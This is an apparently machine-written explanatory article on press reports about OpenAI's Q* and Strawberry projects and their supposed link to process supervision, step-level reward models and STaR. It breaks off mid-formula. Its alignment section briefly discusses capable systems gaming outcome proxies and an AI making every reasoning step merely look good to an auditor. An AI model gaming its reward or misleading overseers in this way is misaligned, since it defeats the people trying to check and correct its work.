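# Press reports on OpenAI's Q* and Strawberry and their link to process supervision

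## Process supervision and OpenAI's work on mathematical reasoning before November 2023

News reports gave an unreleased OpenAI project the code names Q* in November 2023 and Strawberry in July 2024. Commentators linked both names to process supervision, a training method OpenAI had published in May 2023 that gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning. OpenAI released the resulting model, o1, in September 2024 but did not disclose how it had rewarded the model in training, so the model's link to process supervision is inferred.

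### Chains of thought and verifiers

Language models write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and they often get word problems wrong when they have to answer straight away. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models do much better when the prompt contains a few examples with the reasoning written out. The model then writes its own intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model gave 27 when it answered at once. With a chain of thought, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

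Models write longer chains for harder problems, and so use more computation. Researchers use the term "test-time compute" for the computation that goes into answering a question rather than training the model. More computation can't fully explain the gain, though. When Wei and colleagues had models print a row of dots instead of the reasoning, accuracy was about the same as with no chain, so the content of the steps seems to matter.

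Another way to use test-time compute is to have the model answer the same question many times and then select one answer. The simplest selection rule is a majority vote over the final answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) found that this beat a single chain of thought on all four models tested. OpenAI had already tried a more elaborate method, using a second model to choose the answer.

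In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the training problems. It then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those marks. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This is now called best-of-N, here with N = 100.

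With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the gain was roughly equal to that from a 30-fold increase in model size. However, the small model generated 100 solutions per problem, and this extra test-time compute offset much of the saving from its smaller size. Performance rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell. The researchers attributed the fall to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

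### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

A verifier is a kind of reward model, meaning a model trained to score another model's outputs. A reward model can pick the best of several finished solutions, which leaves the generator unchanged. The same reward model can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever earns a higher reward. When RL is applied to a chain of thought, the language model is like a player and each line of reasoning is like a move. The rewards can also come from an answer key instead of a reward model. Much of the later argument about Q* depends on the distinction between using a reward model to select solutions and using it to train the generator.

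Reward models also differ in the feedback they learn from. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on whether the final answer is right, and it yields an outcome reward model (ORM), such as Cobbe's verifier. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, and it yields a process reward model (PRM). *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses the notation p = ORM(q, x) for an ORM, where q is the question, x is a whole solution and p is the probability that the final answer is correct. For a PRM it uses pₜ = PRM([q, x₁…xₜ₋₁], xₜ), where x₁…xₜ₋₁ are the steps so far, xₜ is the next step and pₜ is a probability for that step.

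Outcome and process labels can disagree when a solution reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The problem asks how many masks he uses every two days. Their model calculated six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got 12, which is correct. Someone checking only the final answer would accept this solution, but someone reading the steps would reject it.

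Uesato's team at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision, on GSM8K. They also used the reward models to train the generator, which OpenAI did not do in its later published work. In the PRM version, the generator produced 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM selected one, and the process repeated until the solution was complete. The team then fine-tuned the generator on these solutions. The fine-tuned generator got 12.9% of final answers wrong, and 3.8% of its correct answers rested on at least one faulty step. With an ORM as the source of reward, the figures were 12.7% and 3.4%. On these grade-school problems, the PRM gave no measurable improvement over the ORM.

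Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that their ORM had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. They also had human labels for only 1,560 solutions.

### *Let's Verify Step by Step*

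OpenAI's May 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, far more human feedback and harder problems. Several members of the group later contributed to o1. The problems came from MATH, a dataset of 12,500 high-school competition problems introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). The best language model tested in the 2021 paper solved 6.9%. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

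The generator was a version of GPT-4 trained only to predict the next token, then lightly fine-tuned to put each step on its own line. Human labelers marked each step of its solutions positive, negative or neutral. Positive steps were correct and useful, while neutral ones were valid but got nowhere, or were subtly misleading. The labelers could see the correct final answer but no model solution. After an early phase, they stopped at the first negative step, because Lightman and colleagues wanted to compare outcome and process supervision fairly. For a wrong solution, both then show that a mistake exists, and process supervision adds only its location.

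The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get that many problems, the team moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into training, leaving 500 for testing. The team mostly showed labelers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly despite their wrong final answers, because the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions reach a correct answer.

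The trained PRM reads a solution and gives, after each step, a probability that the step is correct. Best-of-N needs one number per solution, and the paper multiplies the step probabilities together, which gives the PRM's estimate that every step is right. Take two four-step solutions to the same problem, with made-up probabilities:

- Solution A: 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.20 ≈ 0.18
- Solution B: 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.94 ≈ 0.83

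Best-of-2 returns B. A's first three steps score at least as well as B's, but one doubtful step brings A's overall score below B's. B wins even if both solutions end in the same final line, although checking them against an answer key would give both the same mark. Multiplying step scores can also penalize longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.97 each come to about 0.74, which loses to four less certain steps at 0.94 each (0.78). Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias against long solutions. Scoring each solution by its weakest step instead made little difference, with 77.6% on MATH against 78.2% for multiplication.

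The main test had the generator write 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems. Lightman and colleagues also tried questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each. These are the shares of problems solved:

| Test | Problems | N | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 1,860 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 100 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 100 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
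| AP Physics | 45 | 100 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 (competitions) | 84 | 100 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All four exams | 234 | 100 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM's lead over the ORM on MATH was 29 problems out of 500. Perhaps more telling, the lead grew with the number of samples per problem. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM did slightly worse when it had more samples to choose from, the same failure Cobbe's team had seen past 400 samples. The PRM did not get worse on these problems.

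The headline comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step-by-step labels, as the team acknowledges in the paper. The ORM had trained on a different and much larger set of solutions, and its answer-key labels included false positives like the face-mask example. A controlled comparison with human labelers would have cost too much, so the team used the large PRM in their place and trained much smaller models on identical solutions with three kinds of label. Step-by-step labels from the large PRM worked best, followed by whole-solution labels from the same PRM and then answer-checking alone. False positives therefore explain part of the gap between step-by-step labels and answer-checking.

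The paper attributes the rest of the gap to credit assignment, since a reward model trained only on whether a long solution is wrong has to infer where the error occurred. In a July 2023 talk, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman added that a lot more data might close this part of the gap. This concession is significant for anyone trying to guess what OpenAI did next, because a company can produce answer-key labels in bulk without human labelers.

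Step labels were expensive. Lightman described hiring mathematics and physics PhD students for work that resembled a teaching assistant's and paid a little better. To get more from each label, the team chose convincing wrong answers for labelling, a technique called active learning. Using the small-scale setup, they estimated that this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. They also tried retraining the selecting model as labels came in, which one would expect to help more, but this proved unstable and they couldn't find out why. Later groups dropped the human labellers. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a program generates many continuations from a given step and treats the step as sound if enough of them reach the right answer.

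The PRM did best in every subject on the exams, whose questions were published too recently for the generator to have seen them. But the samples are small and the subjects are close to MATH, and the paper claims only that the PRM tolerates "a modest amount" of change. Such models may not generalize far even within mathematics. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing PRMs typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

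### The alignment argument

OpenAI presented the method as a contribution to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, as well as to mathematics. Ought, a research organisation working on AI for reasoning, had already argued in *The spectrum* (2022) that any measure of outcomes is a proxy, and that a sufficiently capable system trained on a proxy will eventually find it easier to game the measure than to do the job. If people judge the steps instead, there is no outcome measure to game. Lightman and colleagues adopt this argument and add that process supervision should produce reasoning that people can follow, because it rewards steps that people have approved.

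"Let's Verify Step by Step" claims a "negative alignment tax" for process supervision. An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by choosing a safer method, and a high tax tempts them to skip that method. In this case, the safer method also solved more problems. The paper says that nobody knows whether this result carries over beyond mathematics.

Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, accepts that the tax may be zero or negative for current systems but expects it to become very high for far more capable ones. Byrnes considers a broader scheme, in which people occasionally pick a random step that an AI proposes and judge how good it seems without carrying it out. Since any step might be picked, training would push the AI to make every step look good to the auditor, whether or not it advances the project. Uesato's team raise a different worry, that the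 written steps need not represent the network's internal reasoning.

The argument concerns what happens to a model when training rewards its reasoning steps, but OpenAI's experiment did not train a model that way. The negative alignment tax it measured applied to choosing between solutions.

### The missing RL step

Lightman and colleagues used one fixed generator at each scale to produce all the solutions, and the PRM ranked them after they were finished. The team did not try to improve the generator with RL. They call this "a natural next step" and say they left it out deliberately to study reward models alone. They use "process supervision" to mean the supervision that the reward model receives.

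OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says that the method "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that humans endorse. Someone who read only the announcement could easily conclude that OpenAI had already rewarded a GPT-4 generator step by step, but the paper reports no such training.

In the July talk, four months before the first reports about Q*, Lightman still listed training better generators as an open question. He found it odd that GPT-4 could be taught to point out wrong steps yet kept writing them, and wondered whether that knowledge could be used to make it reason better in the first place. A listener asked whether synthetic data could replace expensive human labels. Lightman said that the team was exploring this, perhaps by having GPT-4 grade the steps itself, and that the results so far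 were "pretty inconclusive".

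## What the press reported about Q* and Strawberry, and what held up

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. More than 700 employees threatened to quit, and Altman got his job back late the following Tuesday. Journalists were still looking for the reason for the firing when Reuters and the technology news site The Information published the first reports about Q* on Wednesday 22 November. Both outlets linked Q* to the firing, as Understanding AI's _The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project_ noted soon afterwards. Later evidence supports the project's existence much better than its supposed role in the firing.

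### The Reuters story and its revisions

In *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), Anna Tong, Jeffrey Dastin and Krystal Hu of Reuters wrote that several staff researchers had sent the board a letter about a powerful AI discovery. Some of the article's claims were much better supported than others. The table follows the latest wording from Reuters, including the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks.

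| Claim | Who told Reuters |
|---|---|
| Staff researchers warned the board in a letter of a discovery that could threaten humanity | Two people. Reuters did not see the letter, and the staff who wrote it did not respond |
| The letter was one of several grievances behind the firing, along with worries about commercializing advances too early | The same two people |
| OpenAI acknowledged Q* and the letter in a message to staff | One person. A spokesperson described the message differently |
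| Some at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough towards AGI | One person |
| Given vast computing resources, Q* solved mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students | One person. Reuters could not verify this |
| An "AI scientist" team, merged from the "Code Gen" and "Math Gen" teams, was working on better reasoning | Several people for the team's existence, one for its work |

Neither of the two sources specified which dangers the letter described, and Reuters did not report whether either of them had read it.

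Reuters revised the story more than once, weakening it each time. In the early version that NDTV carried, the letter and the algorithm were "a catalyst" for the firing. One source also said Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told employees that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". Murati had been interim chief executive only days before, so this came close to official confirmation.

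The next version, by Tong and colleagues, called the letter only "a key development" ahead of the firing. It reported that Murati had mentioned Q* and said that a letter went to the board, without saying what the letter caused. The reporters also added a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that Murati had told staff what the media were about to report without commenting on its accuracy. The latest version keeps the acknowledgment of Q* and the letter, still attributed to one person, alongside the spokesperson's account. Reuters also toned down its description of Altman's remarks at a summit the day before the firing, changing a hint that AGI was in sight to a hint at "major advances".

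### What The Information added

The Information's report was more technical, and the publication later called it "a tad more circumspect". According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, researchers Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had built Q* on earlier work by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who removed Altman. A demonstration of the system had reportedly been circulating within the company for several weeks.

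The same report traced the work back to 2021, when Sutskever started a project called GPT-Zero to give a language model more time and computing power to produce an answer. The eventual aim was new scientific discoveries. This approach, called test-time compute, is the most informative technical detail in the 2023 coverage, but it doesn't identify a specific method. A model can use the extra computation to write a longer chain of thought, search through partial solutions, or generate many complete solutions for a verifier to rank, a method OpenAI's researchers had used since 2021.

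A week later, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information restated the main finding that Q* could solve mathematical problems "it hadn't seen before", which was difficult for existing models. She also quoted Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, who thought the excitement was overdone.

Pachocki and Sidor, the two people credited with Q*, left OpenAI shortly after the board fired Altman and came back when he did. This fits badly with the idea that alarmed researchers brought about his firing.

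### Denials and partial confirmations

Within hours, a person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing (*A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI has caused a stir*, 2023). The Verge also wrote that OpenAI's spokesperson had "refuted" the claim about Murati's message, but the spokesperson denied only that Murati had vouched for the media reports, not that Q* or the letter existed.

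Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* compared The Verge's single source with the two behind the Reuters story, and added that the dispute was only about the letter. Someone could accept all of the Reuters account and still doubt that OpenAI had made a breakthrough. A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger, a news site, that the directors had received no letter and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) reproduces the opening of that report. Since all these people were anonymous, The Verge's source may also have been one of The Messenger's two, so the number of sources on each side is weak evidence for either account.

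The Atlantic came closer to confirming the project. Two people familiar with Q* told the magazine that OpenAI was working on the algorithm and had applied it to mathematical problems, but they doubted it was a breakthrough that should frighten anyone. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to discuss Q* but told The Atlantic that researchers' concerns had not prompted the board's actions, a more direct denial than the one The Verge had printed.

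Altman came close to publicly confirming Q*. When The Verge asked him about it in late November, he answered, "No particular comment on that unfortunate leak." BGR's _Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?_ presented this as a possible admission. The word "leak" suggests that some of the reporting was true, but Altman didn't say which part.

### Later accounts of Altman's removal

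Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, wrote on leaving the board in November 2023 that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company.

The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey described in detail how Altman lost the directors' trust in a 2025 book. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a published excerpt, lists several reasons. Altman had told the directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved one. He had not told them that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, or that he personally owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. The summary does not list Q* or a letter from researchers among the reasons.

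Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, also from 2025, emphasizes AGI more. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an excerpt in which Sutskever tells three directors that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI". So the board did hear a worry about powerful AI, but as a fellow director's judgment of Altman's character. Seeing Q* may have made this worry more urgent for Sutskever, whose research reportedly led to Q*. This is a guess, but if true, it would support a small part of the Reuters story.

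In a deposition on 1 October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. If so, he was considering it before the demonstrations that The Information described.

In recorded testimony played at the trial in May 2026, Toner said there had been "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she pointed to Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to oversight, and does not mention Q*. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model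 to skip an internal safety review. Lawyers questioning Sutskever about what appears to be the same episode named the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial product. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month.

These witnesses answered lawyers' questions about the firing under oath. They attributed it to Altman's conduct and did not mention Q*, which makes it unlikely that a letter about Q* was a major cause. It is still unknown whether anyone wrote such a letter, and no copy has become public.

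### Why grade-school mathematics would excite anyone

OpenAI's existing models could already do the grade-school mathematics attributed to Q*. The company's GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023, gave a score of 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. By May, Lightman and colleagues had reached 78% on the much harder MATH problems. The difficulty of the problems therefore can't explain why some researchers saw Q* as a step towards AGI.

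The Information's detail about unseen problems makes the reported result slightly more interesting, if it means the system had not been trained on similar ones. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4's training data included part of the GSM8K training set, so GPT-4 had been trained on very similar questions. But OpenAI had also tested both GPT-4 and Lightman's models on problems kept out of their training, so success on unseen problems was not in itself new.

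How Q* reached its answers remains unclear. Reuters' source mentioned "vast computing resources" and said that the results made researchers optimistic about the system's future success. Even elementary results would justify such optimism if the method's accuracy kept rising with more computation, if the model was very small, or if it had learned without human-written solutions. OpenAI has not published the Q* model's size or scores, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) suggested that Q* solved the problems by a "different, more sophisticated approach", but Reuters had not reported that.

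The detail about grade-school math is believable. In a Scientific American interview about OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said of the work two years earlier, and even a year and a half earlier, "We were often thinking about grade-school math problems." That period includes November 2023. Easy problems are also a sensible place to test a new training method, since experiments take little compute and the answers are simple to check.

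### The Strawberry story

Reuters reported on the project again on 12 July 2024, in *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*, which The Star republished in full. Anna Tong and Katie Paul drew on internal OpenAI documentation that Reuters had seen in May and on a person familiar with the matter. They reported that Strawberry was the new name of Q*, but did not attribute this to a particular source. They did not repeat the claim about a letter to the board.

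According to the document, OpenAI wanted Strawberry models to plan ahead and browse the web on their own to carry out what it called "deep research". They would work on "long-horizon tasks", which take many actions over an extended period, with help from a "CUA", or computer-using agent. OpenAI was training and testing the models on a "deep-research" dataset, whose contents Reuters could not determine, and planned to try them on the work of software and machine-learning engineers.

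The document did not describe how Strawberry worked, and the source said that OpenAI kept the method secret even from most of its own staff. Reuters apparently relied on only one person for each detail it reported about the method. According to these sources, Strawberry involved a specialized form of post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a model that has already learned from huge amounts of general text, and resembled a published method called STaR.

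Two other sources had watched demonstrations earlier in 2024 that OpenAI staff told them were of Q*. The system answered "tricky science and math questions" that were beyond the commercial models of the time. This is a much stronger claim than the one from November, so either the project had advanced quickly or the first description had understated its abilities.

OpenAI's spokesperson did not directly address questions about Strawberry, but the company's researchers later used the name openly. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduces its three guests as people who worked on Project Strawberry, and treats Strawberry as another name for o1. Many people assumed the name was a joke about language models miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Noam Brown denied this, saying "We just chose a random word" in a statement that the programmer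 Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

OpenAI's products in 2025 closely matched the document. In January the company released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser by clicking and typing, and named the underlying model Computer-Using Agent, or CUA. In February it released deep research, a feature that searches the web for several minutes or more and then writes a report with citations. In July it combined the abilities of these two separate products in ChatGPT agent, which is nearer to the plan Reuters had described, where the computer-using agent helps with the research.

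Two matching labels, one of them an unusual abbreviation, are unlikely to be a coincidence and are good evidence that Reuters had seen a genuine OpenAI plan. They don't confirm the source's account of the training method, which the document did not cover.

### STaR and what it rewards

The comparison with STaR is the most specific thing that any of these reports contains about how the models learned. STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google introduced it in 2022, in *STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning*. The method lets a model improve on problems with known answers when hardly anyone has written out the reasoning. It works in rounds:

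1. Show the model a few worked examples, then have it write a chain of thought and a final answer for every training problem.
2. Compare each final answer with the answer key, and keep only the chains that led to a correct answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, reveal the correct answer as a hint and ask for a chain of thought that leads there. Keep the successful ones, but remove the hint.
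4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and start again with the improved model writing the chains.

After each round, the model can solve new problems, and their solutions become training data for the next round. On GSM8K, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 10.7% with this method and 5.8% when trained to give answers directly. The 10.7% is still a low score, but the model had produced nearly all the reasoning itself. On a test of everyday common sense, it scored 72.5% with this method and 60.0% when trained to give answers directly.

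Zelikman's team points out that, leaving aside the hints, the procedure resembles reinforcement learning. The quantity it tries to increase is

J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)],

where yᵢ is the known answer to problem i, ŷᵢ is the model's answer, and the expectation E averages over the chains of thought that the model might write. The term 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is the reward. It equals 1 when the answers match and 0 when they don't. The chain of thought has no term of its own, so a good chain and a bad one earn the same reward if they end in the same answer.

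STaR uses outcome supervision, so it would keep the face-mask solution from Uesato's study, with its "2 days in a day", and train the model to write more like it. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that many poor chains pass the filter on yes-or-no questions, where guessing often succeeds, and they leave open how to remove them. The hints add a similar risk, since a model given the answer can write a justification backwards from it.

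Taken at face value, the likeness to STaR is slight evidence against Strawberry using process supervision, but it doesn't rule it out. Reuters' source spoke of similarities, and a developer could keep STaR's loop but replace the answer key with a process reward model (PRM) that discards chains with faulty steps. Uesato's team had already done something close to this when it fine-tuned a generator on solutions that a PRM had helped to choose. Noah Goodman, one of STaR's creators, told Reuters that the method could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence, but he had no knowledge of Strawberry.

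Neither Reuters story mentioned process supervision, and neither did The Decoder's summary of The Information's report. When Tong and Paul explained post-training in general terms, they gave human feedback on a model's responses and sets of good and bad answers as examples, but did not mention individual steps. The closest link to OpenAI's published work on step-by-step feedback in either Reuters story is the name of the "Math Gen" team, and Reuters gave no details of the team's work before the merger.

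## How outside commentators linked the projects to process reward models

The link between Q* and process supervision came from people outside OpenAI. Within two days of the first reports, they were comparing the name and the few published details with research papers and old social media posts. Most thought OpenAI had combined a language model with some mixture of process reward models, RL and tree search, which explores several continuations of a partial solution and keeps the promising ones.

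### Lambert's tree of scored steps

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, published one of the first detailed theories of Q* on 24 November 2023. In _The Q* hypothesis_ (Lambert, 2023), he took the name as a sign that OpenAI was using search. He found a search over individual reasoning steps more plausible than one over whole turns of a conversation, because researchers could already generate and score alternative steps. Searching over turns seemed unlikely, since a person or some other source would have to keep supplying the other side of the conversation.

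For generating the steps, Lambert pointed to Tree of Thoughts, a method that researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind had proposed in May 2023. An ordinary chain of thought follows one line of reasoning to its end. With Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes several possible next steps, evaluates the partial solutions and continues from the best ones. One test problem was the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, or 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. The first branch leads to a solution, since 10 − 4 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24, while the second is a dead end.

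A PRM could do the scoring. On Lambert's theory, OpenAI would:

1. Have a language model write a tree of reasoning steps for each problem.
2. Have AI models score every step, instead of paying people to do it.
3. Train the language model on the scored reasoning with offline RL, which learns from a stored set of outputs, so the model doesn't have to write new ones during training.

The last step would add the reinforcement learning that Lightman's team had left out of its May paper. Lambert noted that most published work used process reward models only to choose between answers, and he expected much larger gains from using their scores as rewards in training.

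He also relied on gossip. People who trained models with human feedback had been talking to him about PRMs off the record for six months, and he had heard that at least one big company was using process supervision or something similar to build a dataset as large as those used for pretraining. He gave Google, Anthropic and Cohere as examples, but not OpenAI. He thought that scoring so many steps would explain the "vast computing resources" in the Reuters story. That might be right, but writing a huge number of solutions and checking each one against an answer key would explain them too.

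### The Math Gen team

Reuters had named OpenAI's "Math Gen" team without describing its earlier work. The YouTube channel AI Explained supplied that background in _Q* - Clues to the Puzzle?_ (AI Explained, 2023). The video's author had found an old post in which Sam Altman praised a "really exciting process supervision result" from the mathgen team and linked to *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Ilya Sutskever, whose research had reportedly led to Q*, co-wrote that paper. In September 2023, Noam Brown, who had recently joined OpenAI, had advertised jobs in multi-step reasoning by citing the 78% score on MATH and promising more ambitious plans.

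The Information's mention of test-time compute also led the video's author to OpenAI's 2021 paper on verifiers, which Łukasz Kaiser co-wrote. Kaiser had reportedly played a key role in GPT-Zero, Sutskever's earlier project. In a little-watched talk, he described having a model number its reasoning steps so that each could be checked separately, and suggested that models might need to be trained as well as prompted to reason this way. The video also credits Kaiser with OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which he did not co-write.

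From this, AI Explained predicted that Q* was an improved version of the Lightman method, with enough test-time compute to push its MATH score towards 100%. That went well beyond the reporting, since Reuters' source had described grade-school problems, not the competition problems in MATH. The dates don't fit very well either. AI Explained argued from The Information's timeline that the breakthrough came before July 2023, soon after the May paper. But in July, Lightman still described training better generators as an open question. He may have been discreet about unpublished work, or the breakthrough may have been something else.

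The author acknowledged that the theory's weak point was its failure to explain the name. "Honestly, it's still an open question," he said.

### Search and planning

In December, Timothy B. Lee arrived at a design much like Lambert's by comparing OpenAI's papers with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaGo had one network that proposed promising moves and another that judged the resulting positions. OpenAI's generator and verifier do roughly the same jobs for mathematics. Lee, who said he had no inside sources, guessed in Understanding AI that Q* was an attempt to add AlphaGo-style search to a language model and, ideally, to train the combination with RL.

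Lee used a wedding puzzle to show why checking steps might not be enough. He asked GPT-4 to seat 15 guests at five tables, given a list of who refused to sit with whom. It filled three tables and then got stuck, because three of the remaining guests needed separate tables and only two were left. Lee wrote that no single step was a mistake. But GPT-4 had put Grant with Ingrid, whom Grant wanted to avoid, so a good step checker would have flagged the third table. Lee's general point is still right, as the dead end in the Game of 24 shows.

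Lee saw human labeling as a major obstacle. AlphaGo could play against itself endlessly because the rules of Go determine the winner, whereas OpenAI had paid people to judge reasoning steps. Any breakthrough would have had to remove the need for human labelers within a few months. Lambert proposed having AI models label the steps. OpenAI could also avoid step labels by rewarding only final answers. The labeling problem therefore gave OpenAI a reason to move away from process supervision as well as a reason to automate it.

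Lee quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as writing that Q* was probably "OpenAI attempts at planning", and that the company had "pretty much hired Noam Brown to work on that". Brown had built a superhuman poker program before working at Meta on an AI that played the negotiation game Diplomacy. When he joined OpenAI, he said he wanted to make the methods behind such programs general, even if answers then took a thousand times longer. LeCun was right about Brown, who did work on the project, but planning can involve a PRM, some other way of judging partial solutions, or just a long chain of thought.

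Later accounts sometimes made the link to process supervision sound stronger. A round-up by The Decoder called process supervision "a form of reinforcement learning" in which the model gets human feedback at each step, although Lightman's team had not reported training a model this way.

The clues about people have held up best, since Lightman and Brown both appear in Sequoia Capital's interview with the o1 team. But Altman's post, the list of authors, Brown's job advertisement and the interest in mathematics would all have been the same if OpenAI had given up on step labels in the summer of 2023 and started rewarding final answers alone. They are good evidence that a team kept working on a subject, but almost no evidence about the reward it used.

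### What the name might mean

The name Q* might hint at the method, if it was descriptive. The forum post _Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type_ collected some of the earliest guesses. Silas Alberti suggested either the solution of the Bellman equation, which is central to reinforcement learning, or a combination of Q-learning and A* search. Mark Riedl suggested something like Tree of Thoughts with intermediate evaluation, and pointed out that academics had been exploring these ideas for a while.

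Q-learning is a kind of RL in which a program learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. DeepMind used a version of it in 2013 to play Atari games, where an action might be pushing the joystick left. The usual notation is Q(s, a), for the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. A star means that the program makes the best possible choices from then on. This optimal value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

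Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is any action available there. The expectation E averages over chance outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. Q-learning starts with poor estimates of Q and repeatedly adjusts each one towards the right-hand side.

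A* finds the shortest route through a network, such as a road map. It keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the length of the route to point n and h(n) is an estimate of the length remaining. If the two methods were combined, a learned value function would provide the estimate, and the search would use it to select which unfinished solution to extend.

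This carries over naturally to mathematics. The state s is the problem plus the steps written so far, and the action a is the next step. If γ is 1 and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else, Q*(s, a) is the chance of finishing correctly if the model writes step a and continues in the best possible way. Adding a line of text isn't random, so Q*(s, a) is 1 if any permitted continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does.

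That is too generous to be much use, since a perfect solver could recover from almost any mistake by starting again. Researchers instead estimate how often the model they actually have would succeed. In *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling* (Rush and Ritter), a set of lecture slides from late 2024, the estimate is

r(zₜ) = (1/N) Σₙ Ver(yₙ),

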